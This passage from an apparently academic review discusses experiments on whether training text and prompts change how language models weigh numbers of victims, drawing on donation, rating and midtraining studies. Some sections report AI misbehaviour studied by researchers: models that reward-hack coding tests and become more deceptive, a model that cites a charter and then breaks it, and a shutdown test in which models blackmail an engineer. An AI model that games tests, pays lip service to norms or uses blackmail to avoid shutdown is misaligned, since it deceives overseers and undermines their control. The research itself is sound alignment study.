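Critiques of scope neglect are usually arguments, while many charity appeals tell a story. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, come closest to comparing the two. They wrote 1,000 matched pairs of short passages about animals, 100 pairs for each of ten features of style. In one pair, the first passage shows a crew member opening a vent, peering inside and beginning to free a trapped animal, and the second gives the same facts as a static description. For each feature, they trained two base models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on the 100 passages that had it, and trained separate copies on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

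They tested each copy on 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. One answer favoured the animals, and the other acknowledged their welfare but put something else first. The score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-animal answer minus that of the other answer. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it. A difference of 0.174 means the pro-animal answer's probability per token rose by about 19 percent relative to the other answer's.

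| Feature of the training passages | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
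| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animals to assert a position instead of describing a scene. This advice fits the results on hedging and sensory detail, which hold for both models. But narrative structure also raised both models' scores, so the results don't show that argument works better than narrative. The passages also contained little argument, averaging about 140 characters, and the "moral vocabulary" versions sometimes changed the reason for an action as well as the words. In the pair about a trapped animal, one passage refers to a moral duty and cruelty, while the other refers to a protocol and the risk of contamination.

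Before this training, both models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the Llama copies scored lower than the original, including those trained on narrative passages. So stories weakened Llama's existing pro-animal preference less than static description did, but they did not strengthen it.

An appeal like Rokia's has several of the features that raised the scores, including severe harm, present danger and emotional language. It also asserts that Rokia needs help, but it doesn't address whether three million hungry children matter more than one. Only the critique takes an explicit position on that, although academic authors often hedge it. If models absorbed only the positions that writers assert, they would learn from the critique to count lives and learn nothing to the contrary from charities. But GPT-5.4's choices between lives suggest that models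 also absorb weightings that nobody asserts, and the 50 questions could not detect such weightings.

In a related experiment, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal professional practice, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Another language model then marked both copies' answers to 26 questions about animals against up to 13 criteria, including attention to numbers. The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent, and the copy trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40 percent.

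One criterion, scope sensitivity, covers whether an answer gives priority to severe harm over minor harm, and to "harm to many animals over harm to fewer". The copy trained on documents did better on this criterion than the copy trained on question-and-answer pairs. This is the most direct evidence so far that training text can affect how a model treats numbers, but it is weak. The criterion combines severity with number, the marker gives only a pass or a fail, and an answer can pass by putting the larger group first without valuing it much more. The documents also contained about 27 times as many tokens about compassion as the question-and-answer pairs, so their format may not explain the difference.

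The advantage did not last. After 2,500 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 48 percent and 42 percent, and after 5,000 they were practically equal. But concern learned from documents about animals did spread to people, as models trained on them also scored higher on a test of compassion for humans than models trained on documents about urban density. This matters because the best-known example in the critique of scope neglect is about birds, and the hope is that a model will apply its lesson to people.

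### Endorsing a norm without following it

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a wide gap between a model's answers after training on documents and how later training affected it. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by deceiving users. Describing the hacking as acceptable in the training prompt prevents this spread, apparently because the model no longer treats the hacking as a sign that it is a bad actor. The researchers wanted to know whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent it.

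The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view. It defended reward hacking when questioned, held its position in debates and approved of its own hacks. The researchers then rewarded it for solving coding problems whose tests it could cheat. It learned to cheat and became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents failed to prevent this misalignment, but the prompt still worked.

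A second set of 19,000 documents succeeded. It described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link that the model did not already make. After the same training in cheating, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the training had this effect alone.

Jose and Stastny conclude from this contrast that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one, at least in the amounts tested. Pretraining had presumably already linked reward hacking with bad character, and 200 million tokens changed what the model said but were too few to break that link. The researchers acknowledge that the distinction is rough, because documents that excuse reward hacking also add an association, between hacking and helpfulness. They tested only one model and one kind of cheating.

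In a programme appraisal, little competes with the idea that more lives are worth more, so the critique of scope neglect only has to add that association. When a model is asked to rate a single disaster or respond to a single appeal, the critique has to override a habit, because pretraining supplies many examples in which the response barely changes with the number of victims. The analogy with Jose and Stastny's experiment is imperfect. They introduced their documents after the old association had formed, whereas a model learns the critique and the habit during the same pretraining.

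The successful documents tied a moral outlook to a type of character, and the outlook appeared once training had produced that character. The critique of scope neglect could work in a similar way, because effective altruists and health economists already present counting lives as something careful thinkers do. If post-training produces an assistant that resembles those thinkers, the assistant could also weigh lives in proportion to their number, much as the mixture account of a model's writers would predict. The critique would only have to shape what the model expects a careful assistant to do, not how it continues a charity letter.

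A norm that a model learns from documents can also be easy to override. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a port where a dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter that shares out the work fairly and never mentions cost. Then they gave it 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the cheapest bid pointed to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, 164 of the examples (2 percent) instead showed the dispatcher breaking the charter to save money, and the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, it still stated the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

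In a version with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples, some models quoted the charter in their written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The worried side predicts that models will likewise criticise scope neglect while still showing it in their choices.

Most advice about charity is ambiguous, as most of the port examples were. An assistant that recommends famine relief may be responding to the number of hungry people or to a photograph of one of them, and the text is the same either way. A few examples that reward the warmer response to one child could therefore determine which of the two a model learns to respond to. But the conflicting examples in the port concerned exactly the task that the researchers later tested, and ordinary post-training may include very few examples that set one victim against many. The researchers also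 ran most conditions only once.

Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never in the later examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained on no text about the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the two clauses instead of showing dispatchers applying them. By analogy, a cost-effectiveness table that multiplies by the number of deaths averted may teach a model more about counting lives than an essay that defines scope neglect.

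### Principles that developers write

Developers also describe in writing how they want a model to behave and build training text from that description. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution and describes it as "a crucial part of our model training process", though it says Claude may not always live up to it. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic data and rank responses.

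*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in more detail. Anthropic trains a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems live up to it. It also writes difficult requests for advice, has Claude draft an answer, and then has Claude rewrite the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the documents and stories together cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. In other experiments, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

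Training on examples that included explanations worked better than training on good conduct alone. About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced misaligned behaviour in similar tests only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the assistant also discussed its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 percent. This suggests that the critique of scope neglect may influence a model more than examples of people taking numbers into account, because the critique explains why numbers matter. However, the models' answers still differed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, which suggests that a model can know a character's principles without fully adopting them.

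These results look better than those from the port or from OpenAI's follow-up, perhaps because Anthropic's later training reinforced what its documents taught. Anthropic followed the documents with training against harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI used no safety training and Baines and colleagues deliberately added examples that broke the charter. The effect of a critique in the pretraining data should likewise last longer if developers also reward the model for taking account of numbers.

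Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in its January version, asks Claude in general terms to take the number of people harmed into account. It lists eight considerations that affect how much weight Claude should give to a potential harm. One is "the breadth of the harm and how many people are affected", because widespread harms are generally worse than contained ones. Others include the harm's probability and severity, whether the person consented and how vulnerable those involved are. The list does not rank these considerations or require Claude to treat a harm with twice as many victims as twice as bad, so even a model with the Atlanta shoppers' elasticity of 0.02 could satisfy it.

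The list also has a narrow purpose, which is to help Claude decide whether a request, such as one about hazardous chemicals, is too dangerous to fulfil. A model could learn from it to be especially careful about mass harm and still recommend a charity because of one child's story. Elsewhere Anthropic asks Claude to weigh individual wellbeing, the protection of vulnerable groups and the welfare of all sentient beings, again without giving a formula.

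OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI tested in its midtraining study whether models complied with clauses from across the document. An overall compliance rate cannot show whether any clause concerns the number of people affected, or how much weight a model gives to that number.

### From other norms to numbers of lives

Most of these experiments measured which of two actions a model chose or whether an answer met a standard. Weighing lives in proportion to their number also requires getting the quantity right. Cook and colleagues used programs that required exact numerical answers, and showed that a model can learn a calculation from text about it. But their prompts told the model which calculation to perform, while an ordinary question about a disaster leaves the model to determine whether to multiply.

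Scope neglect is in some ways an easier case, because models can already multiply and nobody rewards them for ignoring the number of victims the way Jose and Stastny rewarded theirs for cheating. Jose and Stastny's failure to override an association may therefore exaggerate the difficulty. But the synthetic documents were concentrated and repetitive, and many described an AI assistant following the norm, which makes scope neglect harder by comparison. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about compassion worked better when they linked it to AI assistants, and most writing about scope neglect lacks that link.

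A direct experiment would not be expensive by these standards. Researchers could train separate copies of one base model on essays that criticise scope neglect, on worked appraisals that multiply by the number of lives, or on unrelated text of the same length. After giving every copy the same post-training, they could ask each one to value programmes that save 20, 2,000 or 200,000 people, presenting one programme at a time, and compare the elasticities. Repeating the questions inside charity letters would show whether any effect persists in the kind of text where people most often neglect numbers. Researchers could also ask each copy whether numbers should matter and compare its answer with its valuations, to see whether it applies the principle or only states it.

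## Donation experiments with described and counted victims

Researchers can also test finished models by giving them the charity appeals that reveal scope neglect in people. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten such experiments on 16 models from nine companies, with 51,955 usable answers. They test for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group known only from statistics. Most reuse the appeals about Rokia and about millions of hungry people that Small and colleagues showed to people in Pennsylvania.

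The identifiable victim effect overlaps with scope neglect, but a model could show one without the other. The two appeals differ in the number of victims and in whether the reader learns a child's name, age and circumstances and what the money will buy. A model might favour Rokia because the money would provide food, schooling and medical care to a particular child, and still give a lot of weight to the number of victims. Only two of the ten experiments vary that number directly.

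### A five-dollar gift

In a typical prompt, the model plays a participant in a behavioural economics study who should answer "naturally and honestly as a person would". It reads that it has earned $5 for completing a survey and can give any part of it to Save the Children, to help with a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia. It then reads either the appeal for Rokia or a list of facts about hunger and displacement among some 21 million people in four countries. The model must answer "How much of your $5.00 would you donate?" with a whole number of dollars from 0 to 5, then rate its feelings about the appeal and explain its choice.

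Raiyan ran each condition three times at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, and ten times at 0.7, where answers vary more. The appeals came in several wordings and featured other children besides Rokia. The tests took place in March and early April 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

In the first experiment, models gave an average of $4.06 to a described child and $3.79 to statistical victims. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, is 0.22, a small effect by the usual convention. A meta-analysis of human experiments with a single described victim found an average d of about 0.10, so Raiyan concludes that the effect is about twice as large in models.

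Both numbers in that comparison are doubtful. An appendix splits the models' results by temperature and gives average gifts of $3.62 and $3.32 at temperature 0, and $3.52 and $3.40 at 0.7. An overall average should fall between the averages of its two parts, but the overall averages here, $4.06 and $3.79, are higher than both. The pooled results give every model equal weight however many answers it supplied, which may explain some of the discrepancy. About three quarters of the answers came from the higher temperature, where d was only 0.10, the same as the human figure. The human effect is also in doubt, because Maier, Wong and Feldman found no identifiable victim effect when they repeated the experiment by Small and colleagues with hypothetical donations.

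The size of the effect also depends heavily on the appeal. In another of Raiyan's experiments, models read about a seriously ill child in the United States, Moldova or Mali, or read statistics about sick and poor children in the same region. The effect size d ranged from 0.99 for the African appeals to 1.26 for the American ones. One possible reason is that, in the prompt, the donation was for "the medical treatment described below", which fits a child in a clinic much better than a paragraph of poverty rates. Adding personal details did not steadily raise gifts. Models gave $0.38 more to "a 7-year-old child" than to a child of unstated age, but adding her sex, name and home town lowered the average to $3.27. It rose to $3.62 only with a full life story.

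### Differences between models

The models differ widely, which the pooled average does not show. The table gives results for ten of the 16 models in the first experiment, ordered from the strongest preference for the described child to the strongest preference for the statistical victims.

| Model | Gift to described child | Gift to statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
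| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

Because d divides the gap by the spread of the answers, a tiny gap can look important when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30, but the gap is five cents and not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's preference for the statistical victims is larger, at 68 cents. Kimi K2.5's result, the most extreme in the study, appears to rest on 35 usable answers, compared with 130 for most models.

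Two models always gave the full $5, and leaving them out raises the pooled d to 0.27. Three more always gave $5 to a described child. A model that gives the maximum can't show a stronger preference for that child, so the cap may hide part of the effect. It may also hide sensitivity to numbers, since a model that gives $5 to one child can't give more to help millions.

Some results reverse when the temperature changes. GPT-5.2 favoured the described child at temperature 0, with a d of 0.44, but strongly favoured the statistical victims at 0.7, with a d of −1.57. GPT-OSS-120B moved the other way, from −0.39 to 2.64. The results at temperature 0 are fragile because repeated runs mostly return the same answer, so each model's score depends on a handful of wordings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero at 0.7 and −0.68 at 0. The −0.68 is the score it would get if 3 of its 15 gifts to described children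 were $2 and all its other gifts were $3, and a single wording, run three times, could have produced those three $2 gifts.

The two versions of Llama 3 70B provide the study's only usable comparison of a model before and after post-training. The preference for a described victim grew from d = 0.47 in the base model to d = 1.38 in the post-trained model, whereas the optimists' argument requires it to shrink. Raiyan suggests that post-training amplifies the preference because human raters reward warm, sympathetic answers.

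In dollars, though, the gap hardly differs between the two versions. The base model gave the described child 86 cents more than the statistical victims, and the post-trained model gave 99 cents more. The d nearly tripled mainly because the typical spread of the answers fell from about $1.83 to $0.72. Post-training made the model more generous and much more consistent. The $5 cap may have kept the gap from growing. Raiyan also cautions that the versions may differ in training data and other respects, and treats the comparison as suggestive. The smaller Llama pair can't show whether post-training changes the gap, since the base version often failed to follow the answer format and the post-trained version always gave $5.

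Training a model to reason doesn't explain the reversals either. Raiyan groups GPT-5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 as reasoning or frontier models that lean toward utilitarian answers. But GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also trained to reason before it answers, has the second-largest preference for the described child. The smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, has a d of −0.19.

### Teaching models about the bias

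The second experiment is the closest test of whether the critique changes a model's choices. In half of the prompts, a short lesson came before the appeal. Small and colleagues had written the lesson for their human participants, and it explains that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. It contrasts the $700,000 that people sent for "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas, with the weak response to the thousands of children who will die in car accidents. The table compares the lesson's effect on people and on models.

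| | Gap in favour of described victim, no lesson | Change in gift to described victim | Change in gift to statistical victims | Gap after lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.66 | −$1.47 | +$0.09 | $0.10 |
| Models | $0.36 | $0.00 | −$0.18 | $0.54 |

After the lesson, people gave Rokia only $1.36. Small and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion, because learning about the bias reduced total giving and helped nobody. But it did make people treat described and statistical victims more consistently. Models that read the lesson gave the described child the same amount as before and the statistical victims less, so the lesson made the models less consistent.

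The lesson lowered average giving in both people and models, but the fall came entirely from the described victim in people and entirely from the statistical victims in models. The gap in giving between the two kinds of victim nearly closed in people and widened by half in models. Only GPT-OSS-20B resembled the human participants, giving less to the described child without giving less to the statistical victims. The human result is imprecise, since the experiment had only 121 participants in four groups, but the mismatch still contradicts Raiyan's claim that the models' pattern "closely replicates" the human one.

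A summary table in Raiyan's discussion shows the lesson reducing the identifiable victim effect from a d of 0.35 to 0.19, but the gap between the reported averages grew. The 0.19 also appears earlier in the paper as the size of the drop in gifts to statistical victims, so the table probably has a different quantity in that column.

Raiyan reports that 94.5 percent of models correctly identified and defined the identifiable victim effect when asked, which suggests that their failure was not due to ignorance. The percentage must refer to answers, since no whole number of models out of 16 gives it. But the question in the appendix names the effect and asks whether the model is aware of it and whether it influenced the model's choice. A model can say yes without being able to explain the effect. Even a model that can define the effect perfectly may know that people favour described victims without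 holding that they shouldn't.

The third experiment added the missing judgment in one version of its text, which called the preference for described victims irrational and told the model to be consistent and put resources "where they can do the most good". Models gave more overall after reading this, but the gap between the two appeals was still 0.27 in Cohen's d. The gap was 0.35 when the text said that people react more to specific victims and 0.30 when it said that they react less to statistics. The three gaps did not differ significantly. Small and colleagues had tested the last two wordings on 99 people, who gave between $1.00 and $1.43 in every group and showed no significant preference for Rokia under either wording.

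So even an explicit critique in the prompt hardly reduced the preference. This counts against the optimists' expectation that a model will apply a critique it met much earlier, in training. The instruction was hard to follow, though, because each model saw one appeal and had no memory of the other. To be consistent, it had to work out what it would have given in a case it had never seen. A model that decided to do the most good could also reasonably raise both gifts by the same amount, which would leave the gap unchanged.

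### Step-by-step reasoning

In the sixth experiment, Raiyan prompted models to reason in different ways. Ordinary chain of thought increased their gifts to the described child. Raiyan had expected it to make the models more analytical and reduce those gifts, much as deliberation had done in people.

| Reasoning requested | Gift to described child | Gift to statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
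| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| About the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| About cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The ordinary instruction was less neutral than it sounds. It directed the model to consider the situation, the impact of the gift, "how many people could be helped" and the most effective use of the money. Gifts to the described child rose by 26 cents and gifts to the millions by one cent, even though a prompt about numbers and effectiveness seems likely to bring out the economists' rule.

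Raiyan proposes that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, so the reasoning comes to support the model's first reaction. This is plausible, but the study did not examine the reasoning to check it. The prompts also make it hard to know how much reasoning took place. They included instructions to think before answering, then to reply in an exact format, with the donation on the first line and the explanation on the last. A model that followed the format would have stated its donation before writing any reasons. DeepSeek R1, however, reasons before every answer even when not asked to.

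Only the instruction to consider lives saved per dollar and total welfare removed the preference for the described child. It raised gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts to the child by 15. In the experiments by Small and colleagues, prompting people to calculate made them give less to Rokia, but here models gave more to both kinds of victim. Both optimists and the worried side expected such a prompt to produce more analytical choices, so the result doesn't favor either view. The contrast with the ordinary instruction is more informative, because models could set aside the preference when told which calculation to make but did not choose that calculation themselves when told only to think about impact.

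A d of zero isn't evidence that models weigh the number of victims, either. When told to reason about cost-effectiveness, models gave $3.15 to one child and $3.23 to a cause affecting some 21 million people. If that difference is treated as a response to the number in need, the elasticity is about 0.002. The instruction removed the described child's advantage, but the study can't show whether it made models weigh how many people a gift would help.

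A milder manipulation also changed the models' donations. In the fifth experiment, the models first answered either five arithmetic problems or five questions about feelings, such as what the word "baby" evokes. They gave the described child $3.35 after the questions about feelings and $2.84 after the arithmetic, while gifts to statistical victims changed little. Small and colleagues found the same pattern in people with nearly the same exercises. The summary table lists arithmetic as reducing d by 84 percent, from 0.51 to 0.08, but the 0.51 is from models that answered the questions about feelings. This experiment had no group without an exercise. In the other experiments, models given no exercise or lesson usually had a d of around 0.15, so arithmetic probably removed about half of a small effect.

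### From one victim to three million

The seventh experiment varied the number of victims in six steps from 1 to 3,000,000. Average gifts fell from $3.29 for one victim to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28 percent. That gives an elasticity of ln(2.38/3.29) / ln(3,000,000), or about −0.02. The Atlanta shoppers' elasticity was about 0.02. Both are close to zero, but the models' gifts fell as the number of victims rose.

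Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, another name for psychic numbing. In the usual account, the total response still rises with the number of victims, but here it fell. The number of victims explained only 6 percent of the variation in gifts, even with the better-fitting logarithmic curve. Llama 3 70B's gifts followed the downward curve fairly closely, while the number of victims explained none of the variation for Granite 3.3 8B and Qwen3-235B.

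The drop may partly reflect the identifiable victim effect, because moving from one victim to many also replaces a described person with a statistic. The example prompt for one victim describes Amara, a six-year-old from Mali. The example for 100,000 victims names no one and compares the children to the crowd in a large football stadium.

With a $5 budget, no model could pass this test by the proportional standard. A model that gave one cent for a single victim would have to give $30,000 for three million. The average gift for one victim was already $3.29, so even giving the full $5 for three million would have produced an elasticity of only 0.03. Because the experiment imposed this limit, the flat response doesn't prove that models can't weigh numbers.

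The cap can't explain why gifts went down, because models had room to give more. They may have judged that $5 achieves less against a vast crisis. Small and colleagues consider this "drop in the bucket" explanation for people, who care more about ten deaths in a community of 200 than about ten deaths in a country of millions. A single described victim is the extreme case, since helping her solves the whole problem presented. Small and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because arithmetic problems reduced gifts to Rokia without making any larger group of victims more prominent. In any case, the explanation could justify equal gifts but not smaller ones.

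The eighth experiment uses smaller numbers, with either one child or eight in a medical centre. When the children had no names or stories, models gave an average of $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for eight. When every child had a name, an age and a short biography, the averages were $3.598 and $3.594. Raiyan describes this as "perfect quantity neglect". It is the study's cleanest evidence that the number of victims doesn't change how much models give, because description was nearly equal in both conditions and models could have given $1.40 more than the $3.60 average.

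Even so, the prompts do not give the price of treatment or what $5 would contribute. If the hospital needs a fixed sum to treat all eight children, a gift to the group could help eight times as many people. If it treats them one at a time, $5 does the same amount of good in either case, and an equal gift is correct. A model has to guess which case applies, so the prompt would be a better test if it stated how many children each possible gift would save.

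The result also differs from earlier work on people, in which the psychologists Kogut and Ritov found that names and pictures raised giving to a single child but not to a group of eight. In models, full descriptions raised gifts to both, and slightly more for the group. Models' ratings of their own distress accounted statistically for 27 percent of the effect of description on gifts, and ratings of empathy for 6 percent. These figures are weak evidence that anything like distress drives the gifts, because a model states its donation first and may then generate ratings that match it.

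### Both causes in one prompt

The fourth experiment tested joint evaluation by presenting Rokia and the wider crisis in one prompt. In separate prompts, models gave $2.94 to the described child and $2.78 to the statistical victims. Raiyan reports an average of $2.85 when both causes appeared together, and concludes that joint evaluation reduces the identifiable victim effect from d = 0.14 to d = 0.07.

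That conclusion compares the wrong amounts. The 0.07 measures the difference between gifts to the described child alone and gifts in the combined prompt. It doesn't measure whether models treated the two causes more equally when they could see both. For that, one has to look at how they divided the $5, and there they gave $2.47 to Rokia, $1.28 to a general fund for the crisis and kept $1.31. Rokia received about two thirds of the money donated, and the gap between the causes grew from 16 cents to $1.19. (The three averages add up to $5.06. Rounding can't account for six cents, so some answers probably broke the rule that the amounts must total $5.)

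People responded differently to seeing both. When Small and colleagues added the statistics to the appeal for Rokia in their third study, the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43, close to the $1.14 that people gave after reading the statistics alone. Participants who saw both could give only to Rokia's appeal, so the experiment shows that the numbers reduced their sympathy but doesn't show how they would have divided the money.

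The models' split fits poorly with the prediction that side-by-side comparison makes a model attend to numbers, but it isn't clearly a mistake. The prompt contrasts helping Rokia with giving to a fund for a crisis "affecting millions", but a dollar sent to the fund won't help millions. Without knowing what each dollar achieves, a donor who cares only about the number of lives has no clear reason to prefer either option.

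Comparisons can also change a model's choices in ways unrelated to numbers. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured ethnic minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked appeals side by side. They mostly split $10,000 equally among appeals that differed only in the applicants' names. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the test less obvious, the gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. A model that treats groups equally in an obvious comparison may therefore not do so in a realistic one. In the Rokia prompt, models leaned toward the child even though the comparison is fairly obvious.

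### Answering as a person would

Raiyan instructed the models to answer "as a person would" in the second through tenth experiments, which complicates the interpretation of nearly all the study's results. A model that follows this instruction well should predict how a typical participant behaves, and typical participants neglect numbers. The instruction may also have shaped how the models responded to the lesson. A donor who wants to do better can take a text explaining that statistics seldom move people as a warning, but a model playing a typical person can take it as a description of the role. The models cut their gifts to the statistical victims, which fits that description.

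Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, provides direct evidence that such framing can create an effect. Bose reran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else in a group gives the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the second-largest identifiable victim effect, never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but did so 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the right answer. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models. But when Bose also described Llama 3.3 70B as warm and cooperative, it conformed 46 percent of the time on the classic task and 4 percent on a version with invented symbols, so it may have been recalling the famous study.

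The models were more likely drawing on a general picture of how people give than recalling particular experiments. They could have recalled the Rokia experiment too, since Raiyan reused its appeals almost word for word and told them that they were in a behavioural economics study. But the lesson also came from that experiment, where it reduced gifts to Rokia, and it didn't reduce the models' gifts to her. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, descriptions raised gifts for one child and not for eight, and the models didn't show that pattern either.

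The first experiment could have separated a model's own advice from its imitation of a participant. Some prompts assigned no role, and others cast the model as an adviser helping someone decide how much to give. The experiment also asked some models what a person should donate instead of what they would donate. These versions are much closer to how people use an assistant, but Raiyan combines them and does not report whether the effect was smaller when the model was not playing a participant.

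Human patterns of sympathy can appear without such a role. Lukk told models only that they were evaluating requests for funding, and they still gave more to applicants who had lost a job through weak sales than through drinking, as people tend to do. This difference was far larger than those by race or gender, and it held across models and formats. Many people would openly defend this judgment, but few would defend giving less because more children are hungry. A model in its ordinary role might well copy the judgment about job loss but not the tendency to give less when more children are hungry. The quickest way to find out would be the breakdown by role that the first experiment left out.

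## Ratings of small and large amounts, alone and side by side

Raiyan's donation prompts capped every gift at $5 and often changed the description of the victims along with their number. Questions about money allow a simpler test, because only the amount has to change. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12. They also asked the models to choose between gambles and sure sums over the same range.

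Each model played a participant in a decision-making study. It read that it would pick one of two shapes at random and would win (or lose) a stated sum if it picked the correct one. It then rated that outcome from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg ran each of the nine post-trained models 30 times. The tenth model was a base model that they had tested a few months earlier.

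### One amount at a time

In the main condition every rating came from a fresh prompt that mentioned only one win or loss, which makes it a separate evaluation. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a power function:

rating = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the rating of £1, and the exponent ρ (rho) is the elasticity of the rating. The formula for losses has a minus sign and its own β and ρ. If ρ is 0.1, multiplying a sum by ten multiplies its rating by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. Going from 20p to £12, a sixtyfold increase, would then raise the rating by only about half.

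The nine post-trained models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. GPT-4o mini's ratings were the flattest. It rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate a £12 win higher. But the top of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the model also rated a £1 loss at about −30 and a £12 loss at about −31, with 19 points of the scale unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated wins of £1 and £12 at about 25 and 27.

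A prompt that shows one amount also gives no indication of whether £12 is the largest or smallest sum in the study. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that they did not try a wider or unlimited scale, which would show how much of the flatness in the ratings comes from the response format.

Flat ratings of small winnings are not obviously a mistake either. Few people would say that £12 feels sixty times as good as 20p. Marks and Vollberg compare the models' exponents with a well-known human estimate of 0.88, but that figure comes from people's choices. In the human experiment they adapted, participants rated many amounts one after another and could remember their earlier answers. The low exponents therefore don't establish that models are more numb to amounts than people are.

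Most models also rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size, whereas people in the human experiment rated the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and equal losses at about −26. If models treated lives the same way, their ratings would depend on whether a question described people as saved or as dying.

### With other amounts in view

Marks and Vollberg tested two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in two further conditions. In one, the model answered questions one at a time, with its earlier questions and answers in the prompt. In the other, it received all 40 wins and losses in one list and returned a list of ratings. The table gives the exponents and the ratings that the fitted curves imply for wins of £1 and £10.

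| Model | What the model could see | ρ, gains | ρ, losses | Rating of £1 win | Rating of £10 win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | One amount | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Its earlier answers | 0.56 | 0.53 | 11 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All amounts | 0.96 | 0.87 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5 nano | One amount | 0.16 | 0.17 | 27 | 39 |
| GPT-5 nano | Its earlier answers | 0.34 | 0.45 | 21 | 46 |
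| GPT-5 nano | All amounts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2 | 15 |

When the amounts were listed together, both models gave ratings close to proportional to them. Kimi's fitted curve reaches 50 at exactly £12, the largest amount, so the model seems to have used the list to set the top of its scale. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano repeated the number of pounds as the rating, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. As a result, it usually rated a £12 win in the list less than half as high as a £1 win shown alone.

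The runs behind the intermediate exponents differed widely. When the models could see their earlier answers, ratings in some runs rose almost in a straight line with the amount, while in others they jumped to a high level at small amounts and stayed there. One likely reason is that early answers constrain later ones. A model that first rates a £1 win at 27 can't rate £12 proportionally without leaving the scale. The models also gave the first few ratings in each run with little or nothing to compare them with, which lowers the average exponent.

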